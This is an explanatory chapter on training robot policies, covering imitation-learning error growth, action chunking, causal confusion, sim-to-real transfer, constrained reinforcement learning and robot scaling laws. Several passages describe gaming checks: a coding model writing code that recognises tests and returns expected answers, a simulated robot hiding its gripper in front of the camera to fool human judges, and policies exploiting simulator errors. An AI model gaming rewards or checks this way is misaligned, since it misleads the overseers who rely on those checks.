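The argument depends on the policy being able to match the expert exactly. A language model can do this because it chooses from a finite list of tokens. But if a demonstrator turned a joint to 30 degrees and the policy outputs 30.001, the two don't match, and a mismatch like this will occur at practically every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a case in which a learner's error shrinks to 1/n after n examples while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding movements to one of 256 values, as RT-2 does with each change in the gripper's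 position and angle, doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding error remains and can grow.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how. Let x be a machine's distance from its proper path, and let the policy correct it by k times x:

next x = ±1.1x + kx

The sign before 1.1 is a fixed property of the machine, but the developer doesn't know which sign it is. If it is plus, errors shrink only when k is between −2.1 and −0.1. If it is minus, they shrink only when k is between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single k works for both. The recordings don't help the developer choose k, because a perfect demonstrator never leaves the path and so never corrects an error. If the policy ends up with k = −1.1 and the sign is minus, each step multiplies the size of the error by 2.2, and one millimetre becomes more than 2.6 metres after ten steps. Reversing a car with a trailer is similar, since turning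 the wheel the wrong way makes a slight misalignment worse.

This machine is unstable because errors would grow even if the policy did nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also found the problem in stable machines, where a disturbance would die out by itself. They constructed pairs of stable systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Copying the expert's visible behaviour cancels the interaction that was keeping one of them stable, and no simple policy can then work for both.

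For smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current situation, the worst-case error in these stable systems grows at least as fast as 1.05ᴴ over H steps, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200. In unstable systems the factor is 2ᴴ, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid it in the worst case.

A developer might not notice the problem during training. In a simulation of one of the stable systems, a cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error in operation rose. Random movements worked better than any of the learned policies.

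These are specially constructed worst cases, though, and don't show how every robot will behave. Foster and colleagues' walker also has continuous actions, and its performance didn't get worse as the task got longer. A real robot's performance depends on its mechanics, its policy and whether the demonstrations include corrections.

### Chunks, delays and noise

Action chunks can prevent this exponential growth. While a chunk is playing, the policy doesn't react to its own errors, so it can't make them worse, and a stable machine has time to damp them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations. The chunks can be fairly short.

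The proof requires the machine to be stable between chunks. A conventional motor controller helps by continually pulling the arm towards the target position. But *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the assumption in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and found little support for it. Goyal added a small error to one movement and measured whether its effect grew or shrank. In most cases, the change was too small or uncertain to classify. In the clear cases, the effect grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy choose new movements at every step rarely reversed the growth.

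Chunks still work well in practice, and stability is only part of the explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared policies on 90 simulated tasks. Policies that chose one movement at a time from the latest image succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% for policies that used chunks. Policies that chose one movement at a time from an image several steps old did best, at 94.0%.

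Old images can help because fewer errors had built up when the camera took them. They also make it easier to copy human pauses. People demonstrating how to open a drawer stopped for several steps when they reached the handle, perhaps to check their grip. A policy that receives only the current image can't tell the start of the pause from the end, so it waits or moves more or less at random. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, delay alone raised success from 28.0% to 51.6%, while chunks raised it to 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to an averaging effect. A chunked policy learns to predict each movement from many earlier moments, so it behaves somewhat like a group of policies.

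Both methods also delay the arm's reaction to a hand in the bin, so a developer can't choose the chunk length based on success rates alone.

Adding noise during data collection provides the information that perfect demonstrations lack. As a person steers the arm, software adds a small random push to each movement but records the movement the person intended. The recordings then show the gripper slightly off its path and the person's correction. These corrections would show which values of k work in the equation above.

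Zhang and colleagues proved that training on a mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even in unstable machines, without DAgger's repeated rounds. The proof requires that the expert can keep the machine stable and that the machine's motion changes smoothly in response to small changes. A gripper hitting the wall of a bin may not meet the second condition.

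Nobody can safely push a car off course in traffic to record how a driver recovers, so Bansal and colleagues created such examples on a computer. Their first model, which only copied human drivers, sometimes got stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street or hit it. They took recorded paths, moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back. These examples counted only a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the model wouldn't learn to swerve.

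### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can predict a demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and still rely on the wrong evidence. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving model whose camera image includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded actions very well. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a model that waits for the light doesn't brake. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing a pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives well.

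Causal confusion occurs when a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not. When the models drove, however, the one with past positions averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. Collision counts varied widely for both models, but the one with past positions also needed more than twice as many interventions.

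Bansal and colleagues faced the same problem at Waymo. Their model received the car's recent path as an input, and in the recordings a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down. A model could learn to stop only when it was already slowing, so it would never start braking for a sign on its own. They hid the past path in half of the training examples so that the model had to use other evidence.

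De Haan and colleagues propose a more general method. They train one network to work with different subsets of its inputs, then either test it in operation with those subsets or ask an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. This can separate causes from coincidences, but it requires more than a fixed set of recordings.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several related failures, such as a car that stays stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually did. Researchers disagree about whether to call them causal confusion or a form of distribution shift. According to the paper, each failure has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The exception is asking an expert for corrections during operation, which is expensive.

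A VLA may learn to ignore its instructions. If every recording of a certain table shows an arm picking up the salad dressing, the model can predict the movement from the image alone, so training may not teach it to use the words. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a model without any instructions. That model succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions.

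*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for the dressing's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless letters, the robot made almost the same movement as before.

The severity of the problem varies by model and scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested π0.5 with an empty instruction. Its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% in scenes where the objects made the task fairly obvious, and from 92.6% to 5.8% in more ambiguous scenes. Instructions clearly affected π0.5, and they mattered most when the image left several possibilities open. *LA4VLA* (2026) also found that the effect of instructions depended on the image. Telling a model to move up or down produced clearly different movements with the original image, but not when the researchers removed or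 replaced that image.

The study of π0.5 and four other VLAs also found that a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from a model's internal activity with over 99% accuracy. The network contained information about the instruction, but that information often had little effect on the movement. A safety monitor that only checked the network's internal activity for the word "stop" could therefore detect it while the arm kept moving. The risk is greatest when the scene is familiar but the instruction is unusual, such as an instruction to leave a can where it is when every recording shows somebody putting it on the stove.

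### What demonstrations leave out

Developers usually want demonstrations of tasks done well and often discard the rest. The 90 tasks that Lazzati and colleagues used each came with 50 successful demonstrations. One of the collections that Goyal used came from a program that kept only successful attempts. Keeping only successes makes the average movement better, but it can remove fumbles that the demonstrator didn't fix in time. Skilled demonstrators also fumble less often, so the policy has few examples of recovery to learn from.

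Ai and colleagues included failed attempts in π0.7's training, and people marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. But the label is only yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish dropping a towel from nearly hitting somebody's hand.

Near-accidents are rare even in large collections. A kind of emergency that happens about once in a year of continuous driving has only about a 15% chance of appearing in a 60-day log. Bansal and colleagues' data included no real collisions, and they didn't expect copying alone to teach the model to avoid them reliably. They therefore added a separate penalty whenever the model's predicted position overlapped with another road user. They also let some of their artificial paths run into other vehicles or off the road, so that training included cases where the penalties applied.

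Examples of refusal are harder to collect for robots than for language models. Internet text includes many examples of people saying no and explaining why. A typical robot recording starts with an instruction and ends with the finished task, and a demonstrator who refuses to do something dangerous leaves no recording. The data therefore contain few examples of staying still in response to an instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) treats the resulting unintended actions as a separate problem.

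A developer could record people keeping the robot arm still when they receive a dangerous instruction. But the recorded movement would be the same whether the person stopped because of a hand in the bin, a jammed conveyor belt or a moment's hesitation. Unless the developer varies these conditions separately across the recordings, the policy can learn to stop for the wrong one.

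## Learning by trial and error in simulation and on real machines

A policy trained only to copy people gets little practice with its own mistakes, and it is rarely faster or more precise than the people it copies. Reinforcement learning can overcome both limits, because the policy learns from its own attempts. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes training in the real world as slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. Training in a simulator avoids these problems, but the policy must later work on a real machine that the simulator only approximates.

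### One round of practice

To simulate the bracket-picking arm, a program stores the position, speed, shape and mass of every bracket and every part of the arm. It draws what the cameras would see and passes the images to the policy, which outputs a chunk of movements. The program then calculates the forces and updates the positions and speeds every few milliseconds of simulated time. When the attempt ends, it checks whether a bracket is on the belt, gives a reward, say 1 for success and 0 for failure, and resets the scene without human help.

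The program then uses the rewards to update the policy. One common method, GRPO, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on language models. The program runs a group of G attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

R is an attempt's reward, and A is its advantage. If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. For tasks like this one, developers therefore usually start with a policy that has learned from demonstrations and already succeeds sometimes.

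Walking is easier to learn from scratch, because a simulated robot earns some reward for every step it takes before falling. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground in about 20 minutes by simulating thousands of copies at once. The policy then worked on the real robot. Even if the simulation ran no faster than real time, 4,000 copies would collect 55 days of practice in 20 minutes.

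### Domain randomisation

A developer rarely knows the exact friction between a gripper and a bracket, and it changes as the gripper wears. A policy trained with one value may depend on that value. Domain randomisation varies such settings from one simulated attempt to the next, so that the real machine resembles one more variant. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result:

max E[ J(π, ξ) ]

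Here ξ is a randomly chosen list of settings, such as friction, mass, lighting and the delay before a motor responds. J is the expected reward of policy π with those settings, and E is the average over all the lists.

The method can make a policy more robust but less precise. Suppose a gripper holds a 200-gram bracket between two fingers. Each finger must press with a force of at least mg/2μ, where m is the mass, g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. If μ is 0.8, about 1.2 newtons is enough, but if μ is 0.2, each finger needs 4.9 newtons. A policy that can't tell which value applies has to use the higher force every time. This is harmless for a metal bracket, but it might crush a cardboard package.

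*MolmoB0T* (2026), a study from the American research institute Ai2, shows how much this variation can help a policy. The researchers generated 1.7 million demonstrations in simulated houses, varying the lights, surface textures, friction, inertia, joint damping, camera positions and starting poses, and adding noise to the movements. Scripted planning programs performed the tasks and the policy learned by copying them, so this was imitation learning rather than trial and error. But the policy faced the same difficulty in moving to a real robot, and it was trained without any real robot data.

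The researchers ran 120 real trials per policy, each requiring a robot arm to pick up and place objects. Their MolmoBot model succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real data. The researchers also trained a copy of π0's design on the simulated data alone, and it reached 46.5%. They credit the data for MolmoBot's lead, but the model's design evidently mattered too, since MolmoBot scored 33 points higher than the π0 copy, which also learned from simulated data.

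In smaller experiments on picking up objects, more demonstrations improved the results on the real robot, but more variety didn't always help. Adding more kinds of objects helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot, and adding more houses had little effect in either setting.

### Where simulation and reality differ

The same study gives an example of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when behaviour learned in simulation is used on a real machine. A model trained only to open doors succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulated houses. On three real doors, it grasped the handle in 4 of 9 attempts and opened the door in 2. Hardware faults were partly responsible, and nine attempts are too few for a precise comparison.

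Contact between objects is one major cause of the gap between simulation and reality. A fraction of a millimetre, or a scratch that the simulator doesn't include, can determine whether a bracket's edge slides over the rim of a bin or catches on it. In such cases, a small error in the simulated force can change the outcome. *MolmoB0T* lists tasks that depend on such contact as a remaining difficulty, and its simulated tasks cover only rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides.

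Soft materials are harder still to simulate. A position and an angle are enough to describe how a rigid bracket is placed, but a towel has no fixed shape. The simulator has to calculate how each part of the cloth bends, stretches and rubs against the rest, using properties that differ between towels.

Cameras and joint sensors also add errors. A shiny bracket can reflect a lamp into the camera, or a joint sensor may be slightly out of alignment. Randomising these errors in simulation helps if the developer knows roughly what form they take. But training with noise that changes with every image is poor preparation for a camera that is always tilted two degrees to the left.

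People react to how the machine behaves. If a worker finds that the arm always stops when somebody reaches into the bin, they may start reaching in more often. A driver who learns that a robotaxi gives way may pull out in front of it. A simulator that replays how people behaved around the old policy won't show either change. Varying the simulated people's speed and position doesn't solve this, because it doesn't model how their behaviour depends on the robot's.

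### When a policy exploits the simulator

Training searches for movements that earn more reward, so it is especially likely to find simulator errors that make a bad movement look good. Suppose a simulator lets the gripper overlap slightly with a bracket and then pushes them apart with too much force. A policy could learn to jab the bracket so that it flies onto the belt, even though the same jab would only dent a real bracket.

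*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this problem. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′), but J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

A simulator is exploitable if a policy that earns less average reward than another in reality earns more in simulation. For example, if careful grasping works 75% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, while jabbing works 5% of the time in reality and 95% in simulation, training in the simulator would favour jabbing. A simulator can also be inaccurate without being exploitable. If it underestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, it still ranks the policies correctly.

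Language models have a closely related problem called reward hacking. A coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The computer runs this code correctly, but the checker is at fault because it rewards a useless program.

The check on a robot's behavior can also be faulty. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The simulated physics was correct, but the judges couldn't see from the camera's angle that the grasp had failed.

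A developer can sometimes find a faulty checker by reading the code that passed, or by looking at the gripper from another side. Errors in the simulator's physics are harder to find this way. In the jabbing example, the bracket does land on the simulated belt, so the reward is correct for what happened in the simulation. The developer has to compare the simulation with a real arm to find the error.

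The study also proves that exploitation is practically unavoidable when a policy can vary continuously, as a neural network can. The only exceptions are simulators that rank all such policies exactly as reality does, or that rate them all the same. The same is true of reward hacking. If a developer chooses from a short, fixed list of policies, then under mild conditions there is always some imperfect but useful reward that can't be hacked. The study found no equivalent guarantee for simulators. These results show that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not whether training will find it or how much harm it would do.

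Short simulations are safer. Suppose that at each step, the chance of the simulator departing from reality is at most ε. Over H steps, the chance that it has departed at all is then at most:

δ = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

A policy's success rate in the simulator can't differ from its real success rate by more than δ. With ε at 0.1% and 50 steps, δ is about 5%, so a policy that leads another by more than 10 percentage points in the simulator is also better in reality. With 1,000 steps, δ is 63%, and no lead is large enough to guarantee this. The study derives a more general "safe horizon" by similar reasoning.

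### Simulators learned from video

Developers who write a simulator by hand have to build each object and street. A world model can instead learn from video, including video of events that the developer's own machines have never encountered. Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's engineers can use ordinary language to request a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded cul-de-sac, and the model generates camera images and matching data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

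Engineers can also replay a real drive and change what the car did, for example to find out whether it could safely have kept going instead of giving way. The cameras never recorded the view from the new route, so the model generates it. In February 2026, Waymo said its driverless cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds.

The virtual miles can include many more emergencies, but their usefulness depends on how accurate the predictions are. In its announcement, Waymo calls the scenes highly realistic but doesn't report how often a simulated car or pedestrian behaves as a real one would. Accuracy is hardest to check for the rarest events, because there are few or no real recordings to compare against.

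NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can predict video from the movements of cars, robot arms and human hands. For now, NVIDIA uses it mainly to generate extra training data and as a starting point for policies. *Cosmos 3* describes a longer-term aim of providing complex environments in which robots could practise.

Other researchers have used learned simulators this way and found that policies exploit them. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to push a cube into a dustpan. They used an earlier NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Predict 2, which often showed a robot succeeding when its movements should have narrowly missed. They trained the model further on successes and near misses, and added a component that predicts whether each attempt succeeds. After the first round of practice, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube. This was useless in reality, but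 the simulator didn't model the movement accurately enough to show that.

Liu and colleagues then recorded the new policy on the real robot, used the recordings to correct the simulator and repeated the training. The policy's success rate on the real robot had risen from 26.7% to 40.0% after the first round, and it reached 53.3% after the second. On another task, putting a cup on a plate, it rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then to 50.0%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the success rate rose in both rounds on both tasks.

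The simulator predicted the correct outcome for 90% of recorded attempts at the cup task when its training data included the near misses, but for 54% when it didn't. A simulator trained only on successes may learn that reaching for a cup always ends with the cup in the gripper.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give two reasons why these false successes multiply. The world model predicts each new stretch of video from frames it generated earlier, so small errors grow. The policy also changes during training and starts making movements that were not in the world model's training data. Their method starts many simulated attempts near the difficult part of the task, such as the moment before a grasp, so errors have less time to build up. They also update the world model once with recordings of the improved policy.

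On a Franka arm, this raised the average real-world success rate over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%. On a less precise arm, the rate rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. Towel folding improved only from 3 to 6 successes in 30 attempts.

Learned simulators can also help a policy improve more from a limited number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues showed this with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that stood in for the real world. They started with a policy that succeeded 40.5% of the time and allowed each method 2,500 attempts in LIBERO. Training the policy directly on those attempts raised its success rate to 44.6%, while using them to build a simulator and practising in it raised the rate to 69.5%.

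World action models already contain a video predictor, and improving it seems to help them as well. In *WAM-RL*, Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when the result of its movements matched the video it had predicted. Training only the part that outputs movements raised success on short simulated tasks from 68% to 78%, and training the video predictor too raised it to 82%. On a longer task, watering plants, success was 19% before training, 18% after training only the movement part and 22% after training both, but these differences are too small to show much.

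Learned simulators are still not dependable, even with better methods. They produce errors over long runs, and Liu and colleagues left out tasks longer than 300 frames because the video became too blurred. In October 2026, *WoVR+* reported that most existing methods either ignored the simulator's reliability or dealt with one part of the problem at a time.

### Practice on real machines

On a real machine, the physics is always right, but each attempt takes time, and people usually have to reset the scene and judge the result. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained a VLA this way to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The reward depends on whether the attempt succeeded and how long it took:

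- every step before the end: −1
- last step of a successful attempt: 0
- last step of a failed attempt: −C, where C is a large number

A success after 2,000 steps therefore scores about −2,000, which is better than a success after 3,000 steps. C has to be large because if it were only 1,000, dropping the box immediately would score better than folding it slowly.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining reward from the camera images and the instruction. If the prediction improves by more than a set threshold after a movement, the program labels the movement "Advantage: positive" in the policy's prompt. Otherwise, it labels the movement "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from both kinds of movement. In use, it always receives the positive label, much as π0.7 always receives the highest quality score.

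Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with a version trained on demonstrations for each task. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. In another test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, with no human corrections. Practice can remove a specific fault quickly, provided somebody has noticed it and scores it as a failure.

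The reward covers only some kinds of harm. Spilling the coffee counts as a failure, so training discourages it. But a movement that narrowly misses a person's hand doesn't reduce the reward if the drink is ready on time, and the penalty for each step encourages faster movement.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a faster method from March 2026 that changes the policy while the robot is practising. The large VLA stays fixed and proposes a chunk of movements, ã. A much smaller network adjusts this to a new chunk, a. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

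Q(a) − β‖a − ã‖²

Q is another small network's estimate of future reward, based on the robot's current observation. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows with the distance between the new chunk and the original proposal. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues explain in *RL Token* that this turns practice into small improvements on the VLA's behaviour instead of an unrestricted search. The penalty also limits how far the robot can stray while learning, but a deviation of a few millimetres may still be enough to pinch a finger.

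The robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable in two hours, including only 15 minutes of practice data. The median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for a person steering the robot and 228 for the original vision-language-action (VLA) model. Half of the attempts were faster than any human demonstration. On a harder task, inserting a small screw, Xu and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. A person still labelled every attempt as a success or failure and could take control when the robot made a mistake.

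### Learning from a fleet

Corrections that people make while a robot works can become training data for its next version, as in DAgger. In each round of the box-assembly experiment, Amin and colleagues collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with human corrections. They labelled every correction as positive, assuming that an expert always does the right thing. They warn that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts intervene inconsistently.

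A larger fleet encounters rare events sooner. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would encounter a one-in-a-million event about every 100 days, while 1,000 such robots would encounter it about ten times a day. The developer could then train the next version on those recordings, but only after the event has happened to somebody. If no operator or sensor noticed a near miss, the recording may also be wrongly labeled "success".

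Language-model companies also learn from conversations with their users, but a fleet's recordings show physical consequences that text doesn't, such as a bracket slipping when the gripper is cold.

### Limiting the expected harm

A developer can subtract a penalty for dangerous movements from the reward, but then has to decide how many brackets one collision is worth. Constrained training sets a separate limit instead:

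max E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]  subject to  E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

At each step t, rₜ is the reward and cₜ is the safety cost, for example 1 for hitting the bin wall and 0 otherwise. The policy must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost at or below d.

Most methods turn this back into a penalty with a weight, λ, that the program adjusts automatically. The program maximises reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the average is below. Suppose d is 0.2, a fast policy gets a reward of 10 with a cost of 0.5, and a slow one gets 8 with a cost of 0.1. If λ is below 5, the fast policy scores higher and breaks the limit. If λ is above 5, the slow policy scores higher and is more cautious than necessary, so training can swing between the two.

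SafeVLA applies constrained training to VLAs. *VLSA* (2025) describes it as adding safety constraints through reinforcement learning, and criticizes such methods for treating safety as a soft goal. The trained policy does not guarantee that a particular movement stays within a limit. A safety filter is meant to provide that guarantee while the robot is running.

Limiting the average cost also doesn't limit the worst case. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 once in 10 attempts has the same average, 0.1 per attempt, as one that incurs a cost of 100 once in 1,000 attempts. If the first policy causes frequent light scrapes and the second a rare serious injury, both are equally acceptable under the constraint unless the developer gives the injury a much higher cost.

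*ShieldVLA* (2026) makes similar criticisms of penalties based on average cost, which it says often leave some violations or make a policy too cautious. It instead trains a network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid danger. Training improves the task reward while the robot can still avoid danger, and teaches recovery when danger is close. A model that understands images and text scores the danger against written criteria, so people don't have to label every moment. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, the method's safety cost averaged 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The safety cost was still above zero, and the boundary between safe and unsafe is a learned estimate.

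Safe behaviour learned in simulation transfers only as well as the simulator represents the danger. If δ is again the chance that the simulation departs from reality, and no attempt can cost more than C_max, then:

real average cost ≤ simulated average cost + δ × C_max

With δ at 5% and a worst cost of 100, a policy that meets a limit of 0.1 in simulation could have a real cost of up to 5.1. This is a worst case, but it becomes more plausible when training exploits the simulator's errors. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict safety costs during training. If that model fails to predict some collisions, training may favour the movements that cause them, because they appear fast and safe.

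Showing that a skill has transferred to a real robot takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. MolmoBot's 120 trials are enough to distinguish a 79% success rate from a 39% one, but an accident that happens once in 1,000 attempts would have only an 11% chance of occurring during them.

### What updates do to earlier tests

Every round of practice produces a different policy, so the old test results are for a policy that is no longer running. An update can also improve one measure and worsen another. In Amin and colleagues' work on box assembly, the success rate rose after the first round, but the number of boxes completed per hour fell. Both improved after the second round. Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the original pretrained model, not the latest version, to help keep the policy from drifting over repeated updates.

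Methods that learn during operation make this harder to manage. Physical Intelligence's small networks receive hundreds of updates per second, so a developer can't test every version. A developer could freeze the policy after practice and test it before letting it work near people, but the policy would then stop adapting to worn grippers and new parts.

Language models also change often, but rerunning their tests takes little work, whereas repeating MolmoBot's 120 trials means setting up 120 real scenes. Customers may also change a robot's model after the developer has tested it. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a beta programme train its models further on their own data and run them on their own robots.

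## How robot skills grow with data and how well they can be predicted

A company that trains a robot further on its own recordings needs to know how many recordings will be enough. Anyone responsible for safety also needs to know what else the robot will be able to do afterwards. Language-model developers approach the first question with scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a model's error will fall as its data, size or computing power grows. Since late 2025, companies and universities have published similar formulas for robots.

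### How much data there is

Potter's estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good text is hard to compare with robot data, which developers usually count in hours. Reading all that text aloud at 12,000 tokens an hour would take 25 billion hours, while the largest robot-training collection described below has about one million hours. The gap is smaller if we compare tokens with video frames. A million hours of video at 30 frames a second contain 108 billion frames, and the text has about 2,800 times as many tokens.

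Neither comparison is very good. varunnair191587 estimates in *Scaling Blind* that a token carries about ten bits of meaning, which a writer has already made fairly clear. A video frame might hold a few hundred useful bits among a million bytes of texture, lighting and camera shake. An hour of one person folding shirts also counts the same as an hour of footage from many different kitchens.

The supply of robot training data is growing quickly, mostly through recordings of people. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, says its dataset of human behaviour, Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That is about 50,000 hours a day.

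### What more human video improves

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a VLA on video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated how the wearer's wrists and fingers moved and converted this into joint angles for a robot hand. The researchers trained separate copies on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then measured how well each predicted the hand movements in 2,000 new recordings. The error, L, closely followed this formula:

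L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible because L is an average of squares. If D is in thousands of hours, the formula gives sensible errors of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The formula accounts for 99.83% of the variation among the five results (R² = 0.9983).

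Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, so each improvement of that size takes twice as much data as the one before. If this trend continued, the error would reach zero at around 3 million hours of data, so the trend must flatten at some point.

Lower prediction error led to better robot performance. The researchers trained each copy further on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on tasks such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

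Generalist fitted a different curve to its GEN-0 models, which it trained on 270,000 hours of recordings:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants for a given set of tasks. Each doubling of D cuts the error by the same percentage, so the curve never reaches zero. The model also had to be large enough. Versions with one billion parameters stopped improving as training continued, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving.

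In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, trained on 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wore while working. With about one hour of robot data for each task, it averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19%. The extra data doesn't account for all of GEN-1's lead over GEN-0, because the company also changed the training methods and added reinforcement learning.

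Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, isolated the effect of human data more carefully. They increased the amount of human data in five steps from 0 to 7,831 hours and kept the robot data, model and number of training steps the same. Success on four real tasks rose from 50% to 65%, and a score for partial progress rose from 69.4% to 87.5%. Each version made 80 attempts, so the rise in success means 12 more successful attempts, and chance could explain some of it.

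Success depended heavily on the type of information in those hours. Video alone raised it only to 52.5%. Adding the path of each wrist raised it to 56.3%, and adding the finger movements raised it to 65%. A million hours of ordinary video may therefore be much less useful than it sounds, unless software can recover the hand movements accurately.

*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with data and code that others can use. The researchers pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, trained them further on simulated robot demonstrations and tested each on 50 simulated tasks. In scenes like those in the demonstrations, success stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of video. In scenes with added clutter and a different background, lighting and table height, more video raised success from 21.5% to 42.9%, or about eight percentage points for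 every tenfold increase.

Human video apparently helped most when conditions were unfamiliar, which is also when a robot is most likely to make a dangerous mistake. Success rose faster when the extra hours covered new tasks and places than when they repeated the same ones. According to the study, however, other researchers have found limited or inconsistent benefits from human video, so the training method also affects the result.

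### Smooth averages and sudden skills

The largest experiment comes from Dyna Robotics, which says its DYNA-2 model demonstrates the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". The company pretrained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours of human video. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after some training on robot data, these versions averaged 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively on 14 tasks.

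Performance on one of those tasks, turning the key of a lockbox, did not improve steadily. The robot never succeeded with 100,000 hours of data or less, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

A jump like this can happen even if the robot's skills improve gradually. Suppose turning a key takes ten steps, such as gripping the key, lining it up and pushing it in, and the robot must get every step right. If each step works 60% of the time, the robot completes the task 0.6¹⁰ of the time, or less than 1%. At 80% per step, the figure is about 11%, and at 99% it is about 90%. Dyna's results don't show whether this happened, but the same arithmetic applies to any long task.

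A safety team that tested the model at 100,000 hours might have concluded that it couldn't open locks, and so stored medicines in a locked box. They could not have predicted from the average score that the next version would be able to open it. Tests of individual steps might have revealed the risk, because a robot that can insert a key but not turn it is already close to opening the box.

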